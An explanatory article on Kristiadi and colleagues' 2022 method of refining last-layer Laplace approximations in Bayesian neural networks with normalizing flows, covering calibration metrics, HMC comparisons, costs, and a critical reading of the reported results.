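# Agustinus Kristiadi on refining Laplace approximations with normalizing flows

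## How does a Bayesian neural network predict, and what did the paper say goes wrong?

A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over many plausible settings of its weights. In *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig (2022) argued that such networks predict badly mainly because the distribution these settings are drawn from is inaccurate, and less because too few are drawn. They proposed starting with a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, which takes little compute to obtain, and correcting its shape with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one.

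Agustinus Kristiadi was then a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen. He later held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Vector Institute, and Western University, in Ontario, now lists him as an assistant professor of computer science. His thesis, *Low-Cost Bayesian Methods for Fixing Neural Networks' Overconfidence* (2022), which he defended in January 2023, is about networks whose confidence estimates are too high. Part of it deals with inputs far from the training data. For inputs near the training data, Kristiadi offers three remedies: refining a Laplace approximation with a normalizing flow, training the width of a Gaussian approximation directly, and including unfamiliar data in training.

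### Confidence and how to score it

A classifier assigns a probability to every class, and its confidence is the highest of these. In a well-calibrated network, predictions with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. An overconfident network is correct less often than its confidence implies. Kristiadi, with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis in mind, notes that overconfidence matters most where a system hands doubtful cases to a human expert, because the expert never sees a wrong answer given with high confidence.

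The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If a network makes 100 predictions, all at 80% confidence, and gets 70 right, its ECE is 10%. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If a network's only calibration error is overconfidence, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 100%.

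The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The value of $-\log p$ is 0.105 when $p = 0.9$ and 2.303 when $p = 0.1$. Lower is better for both NLL and calibration error, but a network can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, a network that gives every image the same probabilities, equal to the class frequencies, is useless and has a poor NLL, but it has almost no calibration error.

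Overconfidence was the standard finding when the 2022 paper appeared, but it no longer holds for all newer image models. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared several generations of classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Older designs tended to be overconfident, while newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) tended to be underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). Kristiadi and his co-authors worked with small convolutional networks of the older kind.

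### From one set of weights to a distribution

Ordinary training ends with a single set of weights. Other settings would fit the training data nearly as well and would give different answers on some new inputs, and a single setting carries no trace of that disagreement. The Bayesian approach keeps all the settings and weights them by plausibility. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the data:

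$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

Here $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the observed labels. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Its inverse variance, the prior precision, sets how strongly the prior favours weights near zero.

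An ordinary network already fits this scheme. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laplace Redux* that the usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$, and that weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior, up to a constant. Minimizing their sum therefore finds a peak of the posterior. The resulting weights are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, and a network with these weights is a MAP network.

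The trouble is the denominator, an integral over every possible setting of what may be millions of weights. Nobody can compute it for a realistic network, so every practical method approximates. The Laplace approximation is among the cheapest. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian:

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\left(\theta \mid \theta_{\text{MAP}},\, H^{-1}\right), \qquad H = -\nabla^2_\theta \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\Big|_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}$$

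The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian whose mean is the MAP weights and whose covariance is the inverse of $H$, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the negative log posterior. It comes from a second-order Taylor expansion of the log posterior around its peak. The slope is zero there, so only a constant and a quadratic term remain, and exponentiating them gives a Gaussian. The posterior's intractable denominator does not depend on $\theta$, so it does not affect the derivatives. A sharper peak gives a narrower Gaussian, and so does a larger prior precision, because it adds to $H$.

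Because the calculation needs only the trained weights and the curvature around them, a practitioner can apply it to a finished network without retraining. But the curvature at one point doesn't determine the posterior's shape farther from that point. If the true posterior is lopsided, the Gaussian will put too much probability on weights that fit the data badly and too little on weights that fit the data well.

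$H$ also has one row and one column per weight, so the full matrix is too big to use for a large network. The last-layer version fixes all the earlier layers at their MAP values and treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. In the WideResNets that the 2022 paper used for photographs, the final layer typically receives between 256 and 2,048 features, so with ten classes there may be only a few thousand uncertain weights.

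Kristiadi and his co-authors needed something close to the exact posterior to judge their approximation against, so they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a number of steps, records where it ends up, and repeats. In the long run, the recorded positions follow the exact posterior, including its skewness. This takes a lot of computation because each step runs through the whole training set. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) note that some chains in the largest HMC experiment on entire networks needed more than 60 million passes through the data, and that later researchers still doubted whether the chains had covered the posterior. Sampling only the last layer takes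 far less computation, and the 2022 chains passed the standard convergence check. Below, "exact" therefore means exact for the last layer, with the features that feed it held fixed.

### Predicting from samples

Given an approximate posterior $q$, the prediction for a new input $x_*$ is the average of the network's output over all weight settings:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) \approx \int p\left(y_* \mid f_\theta(x_*)\right) q(\theta)\, d\theta$$

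This integral has no exact solution either, because the output is a nonlinear function of the weights. Closed-form approximations exist, but the usual method is Monte Carlo integration, which means drawing $S$ weight settings from $q$, running the network with each, and averaging the outputs.

$$\hat p_S = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_S}{S}, \qquad p_s = p\left(y_* \mid f_{\theta_s}(x_*)\right)$$

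Here $\theta_s$ is the $s$-th setting drawn, and $p_s$ is the probability that the network gives with it.

Most work on Bayesian networks uses 10 to 30 samples to limit the computing resources needed. *Position* (2026), which argues for sampling-based Bayesian deep learning, points out that each sample needs its own pass through the network and has to be available in memory.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an average of $S$ samples, equals the standard deviation of a single sample divided by $\sqrt{S}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, which it reaches only when half the samples are 0 and half are 1. The standard error is therefore at most 0.112 with 20 samples, 0.05 with 100 and 0.005 with 10,000.

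Kristiadi and his co-authors reported errors as high as 0.185 with 100 samples and 0.017 with 10,000. Each is the worst error on a grid of Gaussians, as marked in their figure. They assumed that the raw output of a two-class classifier follows a Gaussian with mean $m$ and width $s$, and converted the output to a probability with the logistic function. They then compared the sampled average with a near-exact numerical integral for each Gaussian on the grid, with means from −100 to 100 and widths past 30. Both errors are about three and a half times the largest possible standard error, which is 0.05 with 100 samples. An error that large is rare in any one draw, but a grid of some thousands of cells can be expected to contain one.

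So 0.18 is a worst case. With a width as large as 30, nearly every draw gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so averaging the draws is like averaging coin tosses. A Gaussian with mean 2 and width 1 gives probabilities with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the standard error with 20 samples is roughly 0.03. The paper's other example, with mean 5 and width 10, falls in between, with a standard error of 0.08 at 30 samples.

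Whether errors of this size matter depends on how the prediction is used. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, observe that practitioners still usually draw the same number of samples for every input and do not control the resulting error. They fitted a Laplace approximation over all the weights of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Averaging 30 samples gave the same top class as averaging an independent 1,000 on 98.4% of the images. Reaching 99.8% agreement took 136 samples per image, or an average of 48.6 when a stopping rule assigned more to ambiguous images. Thirty samples are therefore nearly always enough to choose a class, but agreement on the class is a weaker test than agreement on the probabilities, which calibration depends on.

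### Ten thousand samples against ten

If sampling error were the main problem, a very large $S$ would fix it. Kristiadi and his co-authors tested this by giving the poor approximation, Laplace, far more samples than HMC. They used a LeNet trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Both datasets have ten classes. On the last layer of each network, they ran the Laplace approximation with the full Hessian and 10,000 samples, and HMC with 10 samples, under the same prior and likelihood.

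| Dataset | Measure | Laplace, 10,000 samples | HMC, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ECE (%) | 10.5 ± 0.4 | 3.4 ± 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | NLL | 0.311 ± 0.005 | 0.275 ± 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE (%) | 4.9 ± 0.2 | 4.2 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 0.158 ± 0.001 |

HMC came out ahead on every line with a thousandth of the samples. The reason is easiest to see if one splits the error of a prediction in two. Let $\hat p_S$ be the sampled average, $p_q$ the exact integral under the approximate posterior, and $p_{\text{exact}}$ the integral under the true one:

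$$\hat p_S - p_{\text{exact}} = (\hat p_S - p_q) + (p_q - p_{\text{exact}})$$

Drawing more samples shrinks the first bracket but not the second. Suppose, for example, that a label is correct 70% of the time, and that the exact posterior gives it probability 0.70 while the Laplace approximation gives it 0.85. Ten thousand Laplace samples will average almost exactly 0.85, and that error adds about 0.07 to the expected NLL. If the probabilities from individual exact samples have a standard deviation of 0.2, ten of them will average 0.70, give or take 0.06, which adds only about 0.01.

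On Fashion-MNIST, changing the posterior from Laplace to HMC improved the NLL by 0.036. Increasing the number of HMC samples from 10 to 600 improved it by only 0.005, to 0.270, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

"Sample efficiency" in the paper's title means needing fewer samples for a given quality of prediction. A better posterior achieves this because the average over its samples converges to a better answer, although it converges no faster, since the $1/\sqrt{S}$ rule applies to HMC and Laplace samples alike. How much computing this saves depends on the method. When all the weights are uncertain, each sample requires a full pass through the network. With a last-layer method, the earlier layers run once per input and only the final multiplication repeats, so extra samples already take fairly little computation.

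HMC improves on Laplace much more on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10. An NLL can be converted into the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave the correct labels. On Fashion-MNIST, this mean rises from 0.733 with Laplace to 0.760 with HMC. On CIFAR-10, it rises from 0.851 to 0.854, a gain that would be hard to notice in use.

The ECE of 10.5% on Fashion-MNIST should be treated with some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, the Laplace approximation classifies 90.4% of these images correctly, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 9.6%. The mismatch is larger for the MAP network on CIFAR-10, which has an error rate of 5.2% and an ECE of 10.5%. Either the networks were underconfident in some bins, or the code weighted the bins differently from the usual definition. NLL does not depend on bins, and HMC has the better NLL on both datasets, so the finding that HMC does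 better holds even if the threefold drop in ECE is unreliable.

Part of the Laplace approximation's large deficit on Fashion-MNIST may also come from where the Gaussian is centred, rather than from its shape. Kristiadi and his co-authors chose the prior precision for their last-layer experiments by searching for the value that worked best for HMC, which was 510 for Fashion-MNIST and 40 for the CIFAR datasets. The Laplace approximation is centred on the MAP weights, which were trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. If the training loss was an average over examples, as is usual, that corresponds to a prior precision of about 30 on Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 training images and 25 on CIFAR-10's 50,000. The two priors would then be close on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST HMC's prior would be about seventeen times tighter. A tighter prior pulls the weights towards zero and lowers confidence, but the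 Gaussian remained centred on weights trained under the looser one.

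## How does a normalizing flow refine a Laplace approximation, and what does it cost?

The Gaussian from a Laplace approximation may have the wrong centre as well as the wrong shape. A normalizing flow can correct both by moving the samples. It passes each weight setting drawn from the Gaussian through a function, and training adjusts that function until the outputs resemble draws from the exact posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues call the distribution of these outputs the refined posterior.

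### How moving samples changes the density

Let $\theta_0$ be a setting drawn from the Gaussian $q$, and let the function $F$ move it to $\theta = F(\theta_0)$. The refined posterior then has the density

$$\tilde q(\theta) = q(\theta_0)\,\left|\det J_F(\theta_0)\right|^{-1}$$

Here $J_F$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of $F$'s partial derivatives. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $F$ scales a small volume around $\theta_0$. If the volume doubles, the density halves because the same probability is spread over twice the space. $F$ has to be invertible because otherwise it could map several settings to the same point, and the formula would count only one of them.

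The Jacobian determinant should be evaluated at the point before the flow transforms it. Kristiadi and colleagues mistakenly wrote it at the transformed point, and Jordahn and colleagues give the correct version. The mistake probably did not affect the 2022 experiments, because their flows ran on Pyro, a software library for probabilistic models, which computes the determinant at the original point.

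A flow chains several such functions, and their number is the flow's length. The logarithms of the determinants simply add up. For a general function of $d$ weights, however, computing one determinant takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, which is far too many to repeat at every training step. Rezende and Mohamed (2015), in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*, proposed functions that avoid this expense. One is the radial flow, which Kristiadi and colleagues chose as among the simplest and cheapest available:

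$$f(z) = z + \frac{b\,(z - c)}{a + |z - c|}, \qquad a > 0$$

The function moves every point directly away from a centre $c$ if $b$ is positive, and towards it if $b$ is negative. *The Expressive Power of a Class of Normalizing Flow Models* (2020) pictures this as a nonlinear stretching or squeezing around the centre. A point at distance $a$ from the centre moves by half of $b$, and no point moves by more than $b$. With $r = |z - c|$, the determinant is

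$$\det J_f(z) = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a + r}\right)^{d-1}\left(1 + \frac{ab}{(a + r)^2}\right)$$

The first factor is the stretch in the $d-1$ directions at right angles to the line from the centre, and the second is the stretch along that line. Both factors depend on the point only through its distance $r$ from the centre, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights.

Rezende and Mohamed show that $b \ge -a$ is enough for invertibility. A stronger pull, with $b < -a$, maps different points to the same point. For example, with $a = 1$, $b = -2$ and $c = 0$, the points −1, 0 and 1 all map to 0.

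### One step by hand

For a single weight with a standard normal distribution and $a = b = c = 1$, the determinant is the slope, $1 + 1/(1 + r)^2$, because there is only one dimension.

| Point before | Point after | Density before | Slope | Density after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.75 | 0.054 | 1.063 | 0.051 |
| −1 | −1.67 | 0.242 | 1.111 | 0.218 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.399 | 1.250 | 0.319 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.242 | 2.000 | 0.121 |
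| 2 | 2.50 | 0.054 | 1.250 | 0.043 |

The point 0 moves to −0.5, and its density falls from 0.399 to 0.399/1.25 = 0.319. The median is now −0.5, and the middle 68% of the probability lies between −1.67 and 1. That range extends 1.17 below the median and 1.5 above it, so the distribution has become skewed.

A radial function produces much less skew when there are many weights. A last layer with 256 features and ten classes has 2,560 weights, excluding biases. Samples from a standard normal in 2,560 dimensions lie about 50.6 from the mean, give or take 0.7, and their distance from any other fixed centre varies just as little in relative terms. The ratio $b/(a + r)$ is then nearly the same for every sample, so the function shifts and rescales the Gaussian but hardly changes its shape. The function can produce more skew if most of the Gaussian's spread lies in a few directions, as it may in a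 Laplace approximation.

Shifting the Laplace Gaussian may be useful alone, since it may have been centred in the wrong place on Fashion-MNIST. An improvement after refinement is therefore not by itself evidence that the posterior's non-Gaussian shape mattered.

### Training the flow

Kristiadi and colleagues first trained each network in the ordinary way for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), then fitted a Laplace approximation to its last layer. They used the full Hessian for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only its diagonal for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. They then kept the network and the Gaussian fixed and trained only the flow's parameters $\phi$, which are the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each radial function.

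The aim is to bring the refined posterior $\tilde q_\phi$ as close as possible to the exact one. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \tilde q_\phi(\theta) - \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ over settings drawn from $\tilde q_\phi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Computing it directly would require the posterior's intractable denominator, $p(\mathcal{D})$. Bayes' rule offers a way round, because it splits the log posterior into three parts:

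$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(\mathcal{D})$$

Putting this into the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log p(\mathcal{D}) - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \tilde q_\phi}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log \tilde q_\phi(\theta)\right]}_{\text{ELBO}(\phi)}$$

The last term is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The evidence is $p(\mathcal{D})$, and the ELBO never exceeds $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ because the divergence is never negative. The flow doesn't change the evidence, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. As Kristiadi points out in the thesis, computing the ELBO requires only the likelihood times the prior, which can be computed for any network.

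For a flow of length $\ell$, the change-of-density formula turns the ELBO into an average over the original Gaussian:

$$\text{ELBO}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta_\ell) + \log p(\theta_\ell) + \sum_{l=1}^{\ell} \log\left|\det J_{f_l}(\theta_{l-1})\right|\right] + \text{constant}$$

Here $\theta_l$ is the setting after the first $l$ functions, and the constant is the entropy of the Gaussian. The first term favours weights that fit the training data, and the second favours weights close to zero. On their own, these terms would draw all the samples towards the single most probable setting. The determinants counteract this because they are larger when the flow spreads the samples out.

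Each training step draws settings from the Gaussian, passes them through the flow, evaluates the expression and adjusts $\phi$ along its gradient. None of these steps requires the flow's inverse, which Pyro does not implement for radial functions.

Kristiadi and colleagues trained the flow for 20 epochs with the Adam optimizer, decaying the learning rate from 0.001 along a cosine curve. They switched off the data augmentation (random changes to the training images) that they had used to train the networks. Jordahn and colleagues kept these settings when they re-ran the method in 2025 and confirmed that leaving augmentation out worked better. They also had to stop training early on QM9, a set of molecules, because the flows overfitted. That suggests a higher ELBO does not always bring better predictions on new data.

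Prediction still uses Monte Carlo integration, but each of the 20 settings drawn from the Gaussian first passes through the trained flow. The draws don't depend on the input, so a user could compute the 20 refined settings once and reuse them for every input.

### Why start from the Laplace Gaussian?

A flow can start from any simple distribution, usually a standard normal. Because a standard normal contains no information about the data, the flow has to find both the right region of weight space and the right shape. Radial functions are badly suited to matching the shape. A posterior over weights is typically much wider in some directions than in others, but at any given point a radial function stretches space equally in every direction at right angles to the line from its centre to that point. The Laplace Gaussian already has a centre and a set of widths taken from the trained network.

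The Laplace approximation is also a safe starting point because the flow leaves the Gaussian unchanged when $b = 0$ in every function. The best possible refinement therefore has an ELBO at least as high as the Laplace approximation's. Pyro initializes $b$ close to zero, within about 0.02 for 2,560 weights.

Kristiadi and colleagues compared flows that start from a standard normal with flows that start from a Laplace approximation, at several flow lengths. The flow from a standard normal needed length 10 to predict about as well as the refined Laplace approximation did at length 5. Increasing the length from 5 to 10 raised the training time by 53%, so starting from the Laplace approximation saves roughly a third of the training time. That saving is useful but does little to determine whether the method is practical.

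### A posterior one can draw

Kristiadi and colleagues generated 50 points from a two-peaked distribution and fitted a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with no hidden layers. The model had only two weights, so its exact posterior could be plotted, and it was clearly lopsided. This is common in logistic regression when a line separates the classes well, because larger weights in the same direction still fit the data, while smaller ones soon fit it worse.

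The Laplace Gaussian was accurate near its centre but put probability in places where the exact posterior had almost none. Variational Bayes chooses the Gaussian with the highest ELBO instead of setting its width from the curvature at the peak. Its Gaussian was better but still symmetric. The refined posterior was skewed much like the HMC samples.

Kristiadi and colleagues measured how far each approximation was from the HMC samples using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two sets of samples come from identical distributions. The MMD was 0.040 for Laplace, 0.016 for variational Bayes and 0.002 for the refined posterior. Variational Bayes, which fits a better-placed Gaussian, thus achieved nearly two thirds of the total reduction, and the flow's freedom to change the shape accounted for the rest. The example shows that a radial flow can recover a skewed two-dimensional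 posterior, but radial functions have far less effect on shape among thousands of weights.

Other methods also go beyond a single Gaussian. Some build a mixture of Gaussians one component at a time, with a full round of ELBO training for each. Combining several Laplace approximations takes less computation, but the user has to store all of them. Refinement needs one round of training and one Gaussian. A mixture can cover several peaks, which is useful for the posterior over a whole network but less so for the last layer, where the usual classification loss and a Gaussian prior give a posterior with only one peak. An earlier approach trains a flow jointly with the network from scratch, so it cannot improve a network that is already trained.

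### Costs and limits

Training a length-5 flow took about 3.4 seconds per epoch in 2022 on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, so twenty epochs took a little over a minute. The same flow adds only about 12,800 stored numbers for a layer of 2,560 weights, while the Gaussian's full covariance matrix has 6.6 million entries.

These figures leave out the search for a good prior precision, which relied on HMC in the 2022 experiments. Anyone without HMC results has to tune the value another way. Jordahn and colleagues tried 15 values for the flow and kept the one that predicted best on held-out data. At the 2022 speed, 15 training runs would take about 17 minutes per network, which is still modest.

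Training a flow is also feasible for larger last layers. In a timing test on synthetic data with 4,096 features, Kristiadi and colleagues increased the number of classes from 10 to 1,000, which gives about 4.1 million last-layer weights, and training took no more than about 20 seconds. The test used only 10,000 data points, however. Training time grows in proportion to the amount of data, so 20 seconds would become about 43 minutes on the standard ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million images. A full covariance matrix is infeasible at this size, so the Gaussian would have to be coarser, for instance with the Hessian split into two small factors. The test measured only time, so it doesn't show that refinement improves predictions with 1,000 classes.

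Refining every layer takes much more memory and computation. Each radial function stores a centre with one number per weight, so a length-5 flow over a whole network takes as much memory as five more copies of it. Kristiadi and colleagues had criticized deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, for needing this kind of storage. Every training step also has to run the entire network instead of only its last layer. The 2022 paper refined all the weights of one small network with 50 hidden units, but even 30 radial functions closed only about a quarter of the gap in NLL between Laplace and HMC. For large networks, Kristiadi and colleagues suggested refining only a subspace of the weights, or only the weights left after pruning.

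Refinement also gives up some advantages of a Gaussian. In continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, the posterior from the first task can serve as the prior for the second. A Gaussian prior adds a simple quadratic penalty to the training loss. If the prior is a refined posterior, evaluating the penalty means running the flow backwards for every new setting of the weights. Each radial function can be undone by solving a quadratic equation, but this is slower and Pyro doesn't implement it.

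Refinement also makes model selection harder. The Laplace approximation provides a formula for the evidence, $p(\mathcal{D})$, which practitioners use to compare priors or network designs without held-out data. A refined posterior has no such formula, and though its ELBO could be used instead, that would require training a separate flow for every candidate.

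## Do the paper's own results show that a more accurate posterior predicts better?

Kristiadi and colleagues tested refinement on the last layers of three image classifiers: a LeNet-5 for Fashion-MNIST and a WideResNet-16-4 each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used five random seeds and compared the results with HMC on the same last layer. Each prediction used 600 samples for HMC and 20 for the Laplace approximation and the refined posteriors. If better predictions come from a more accurate posterior, the refined posteriors should predict nearly as well as HMC, and those closest to HMC should predict best. The refined posteriors predicted about as well as HMC on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10, one of them matched HMC's predictions even though its weights were still almost as far from HMC's as before refinement.

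The comparison is also confounded by the choice of prior precision. Kristiadi and colleagues set it for the Laplace approximation by maximizing the approximation's estimate of the marginal likelihood, but for HMC by a grid search on held-out data. The two methods may therefore have been approximating somewhat different posteriors.

### A posterior with one peak

With the earlier layers fixed, the exact posterior has a fairly simple shape. Suppose a training image has features $h$ and label $y$, and the last layer has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class. The image contributes this term to the log posterior:

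$$\log p(y \mid h, W) = w_y \cdot h - \log \sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot h)$$

The first part is linear in the weights. The second subtracts a convex function, so the whole term is concave, meaning it never curves upwards. The Gaussian prior adds $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ is the prior precision. This curves downwards in every direction, so the sum of all these terms can have only one peak. The peak can still be lopsided, as in the two-weight example, so a flow may have something to correct.

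The posterior over a whole network is much more complicated. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so every peak has many copies elsewhere in weight space. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, name this fragmentation as one reason people often consider such posteriors impractical. The last-layer experiments avoid this problem, so they give little evidence about how well refinement would handle it.

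### Calibration on familiar images

| Dataset | Measure | Laplace | Refined, length 5 | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | NLL | 0.3076 | 0.2699 | 0.2699 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ECE (%) | 11.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy (%) | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 0.1672 | 0.1582 | 0.1581 |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE (%) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
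| CIFAR-100 | NLL | 0.9865 | 0.9073 | 0.8849 |
| CIFAR-100 | ECE (%) | 9.7 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

On the ten-class datasets, five radial functions brought the NLL within 0.0001 of HMC's. On CIFAR-100, they closed 78% of the gap to HMC, and thirty functions closed only slightly more. The Laplace Gaussian for CIFAR-100 used only the diagonal of the Hessian, which ignores correlations between weights, and radial functions are poorly suited to restoring those correlations.

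Refining the Laplace approximation raised the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct labels from 0.735 to 0.763 on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.846 to 0.854 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.373 to 0.404 on CIFAR-100. The gain was largest on CIFAR-100, where the Laplace approximation had first made predictions worse than those of the plain MAP network. More than half of the improvement in NLL there only brought it back to the MAP network's 0.9365, and accuracy stayed slightly below the MAP network's 76.5%.

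The drop in ECE is larger than the gain in NLL but less reliable, because the Laplace approximation's ECE again exceeds its error rate on both ten-class datasets. The Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, does not depend on bins. Kristiadi and colleagues report that it also fell, by about 4% on Fashion-MNIST, 2% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100.

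Some of the CIFAR-10 gain may not come from the posterior's shape. With HMC's prior and 10,000 samples, the Laplace approximation had an NLL of 0.161, which is about two thirds of the way from 0.1672 to HMC's 0.1581.

### Does getting closer to HMC help?

Kristiadi and colleagues again used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure closeness. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) defines it as the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, over a restricted class of functions. A kernel $k$, which scores how similar two weight settings are, determines that class. The MMD then has a simple form:

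$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(\theta, \theta')] + \mathbb{E}[k(\eta, \eta')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\theta, \eta)]$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are independent draws from $Q$. If the two distributions are the same, settings are as similar across them as within them, and the MMD is zero. With some kernels, including the Gaussian, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. Its size depends on the kernel and the number of weights, so MMDs from different datasets are not comparable.

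Kristiadi and colleagues observed "a positive correlation" between the quality of the posterior approximation and the quality of the predictions, but gave no coefficient. Across the Laplace approximation, the four refined posteriors and HMC, the correlation between MMD and NLL is 0.80 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CIFAR-100. So the statement is correct, although each coefficient is calculated from six points. The individual CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a closer approximation produces better predictions.

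| CIFAR-10 | MMD to HMC | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.438 | 0.1698 |
| Laplace | 0.299 | 0.1672 |
| Refined, length 1 | 0.346 | 0.1616 |
| Refined, length 5 | 0.290 | 0.1582 |
| Refined, length 10 | 0.130 | 0.1577 |
| Refined, length 30 | 0.002 | 0.1581 |
| HMC | 0.000 | 0.1581 |

A flow with one radial function moved the samples further from HMC's but closed about 60% of the gap in NLL between the Laplace approximation and HMC. With five functions, the flow closed almost all of that gap, though its MMD was only 3% lower than the Laplace approximation's. Increasing the number to 30 made the samples match HMC's almost exactly but did not improve the predictions.

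Fashion-MNIST shows a milder version of the same pattern. One radial function removed 15% of the MMD and 86% of the gap in NLL. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace approximation was much closer to HMC than the MAP network was (0.063 against 0.416) but predicted worse. Including the MAP network lowers the correlation there from 0.96 to 0.29. Temperature scaling, which rescales a MAP network's outputs without changing its weights, achieved a lower NLL than HMC on both ten-class datasets.

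The likely explanation is that MMD counts differences between weights that have no effect on predictions. Adding the same vector to the weights of all ten classes changes every class's score by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With 256 features, an approximation can therefore be wrong in 256 of the 2,560 directions in weight space without changing any predictions. Many other directions probably matter very little, because they involve combinations of features that real images seldom produce. A short flow can improve the approximation in the directions that matter without correcting it in the others.

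A good NLL is therefore weak evidence of an accurate posterior. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, constructed cases where less accurate posteriors have higher test likelihoods. In one, they fitted a straight line to 100 points using a model that assumed constant noise, although the noise varied with the input. A Gaussian approximation very close to the exact posterior had a lower test likelihood than wider, less accurate ones, because the extra width made up for noise the model left out. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. The approximation with the best test likelihood put it between −0.29 and 1.99, so a researcher relying on it would have missed a real relationship.

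The results support only part of the 2022 claim, that training a flow towards the exact posterior improves predictions. They don't show that predictions keep improving as the posterior becomes more accurate, and on CIFAR-10 predictions get worse as it does so from flow length 5 onwards.

### Unfamiliar images

A network should assign low confidence to an image unlike anything in its training set. To measure this, a tester sets a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images pass. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images that also pass, so lower is better. Guessing at random would score 95%.

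For networks trained on CIFAR-10, refinement with five functions lowered the average FPR95 from 49.2% to 46.8%, compared with 46.0% for HMC. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the average from 79.6% to 77.8%, the same as HMC. On Fashion-MNIST, refinement raised the average FPR95, but Kristiadi and colleagues report those results only in the appendix.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Laplace | Refined, length 5 | HMC |
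|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 38.3 | 38.2 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 51.1 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST (letters) | 84.7 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
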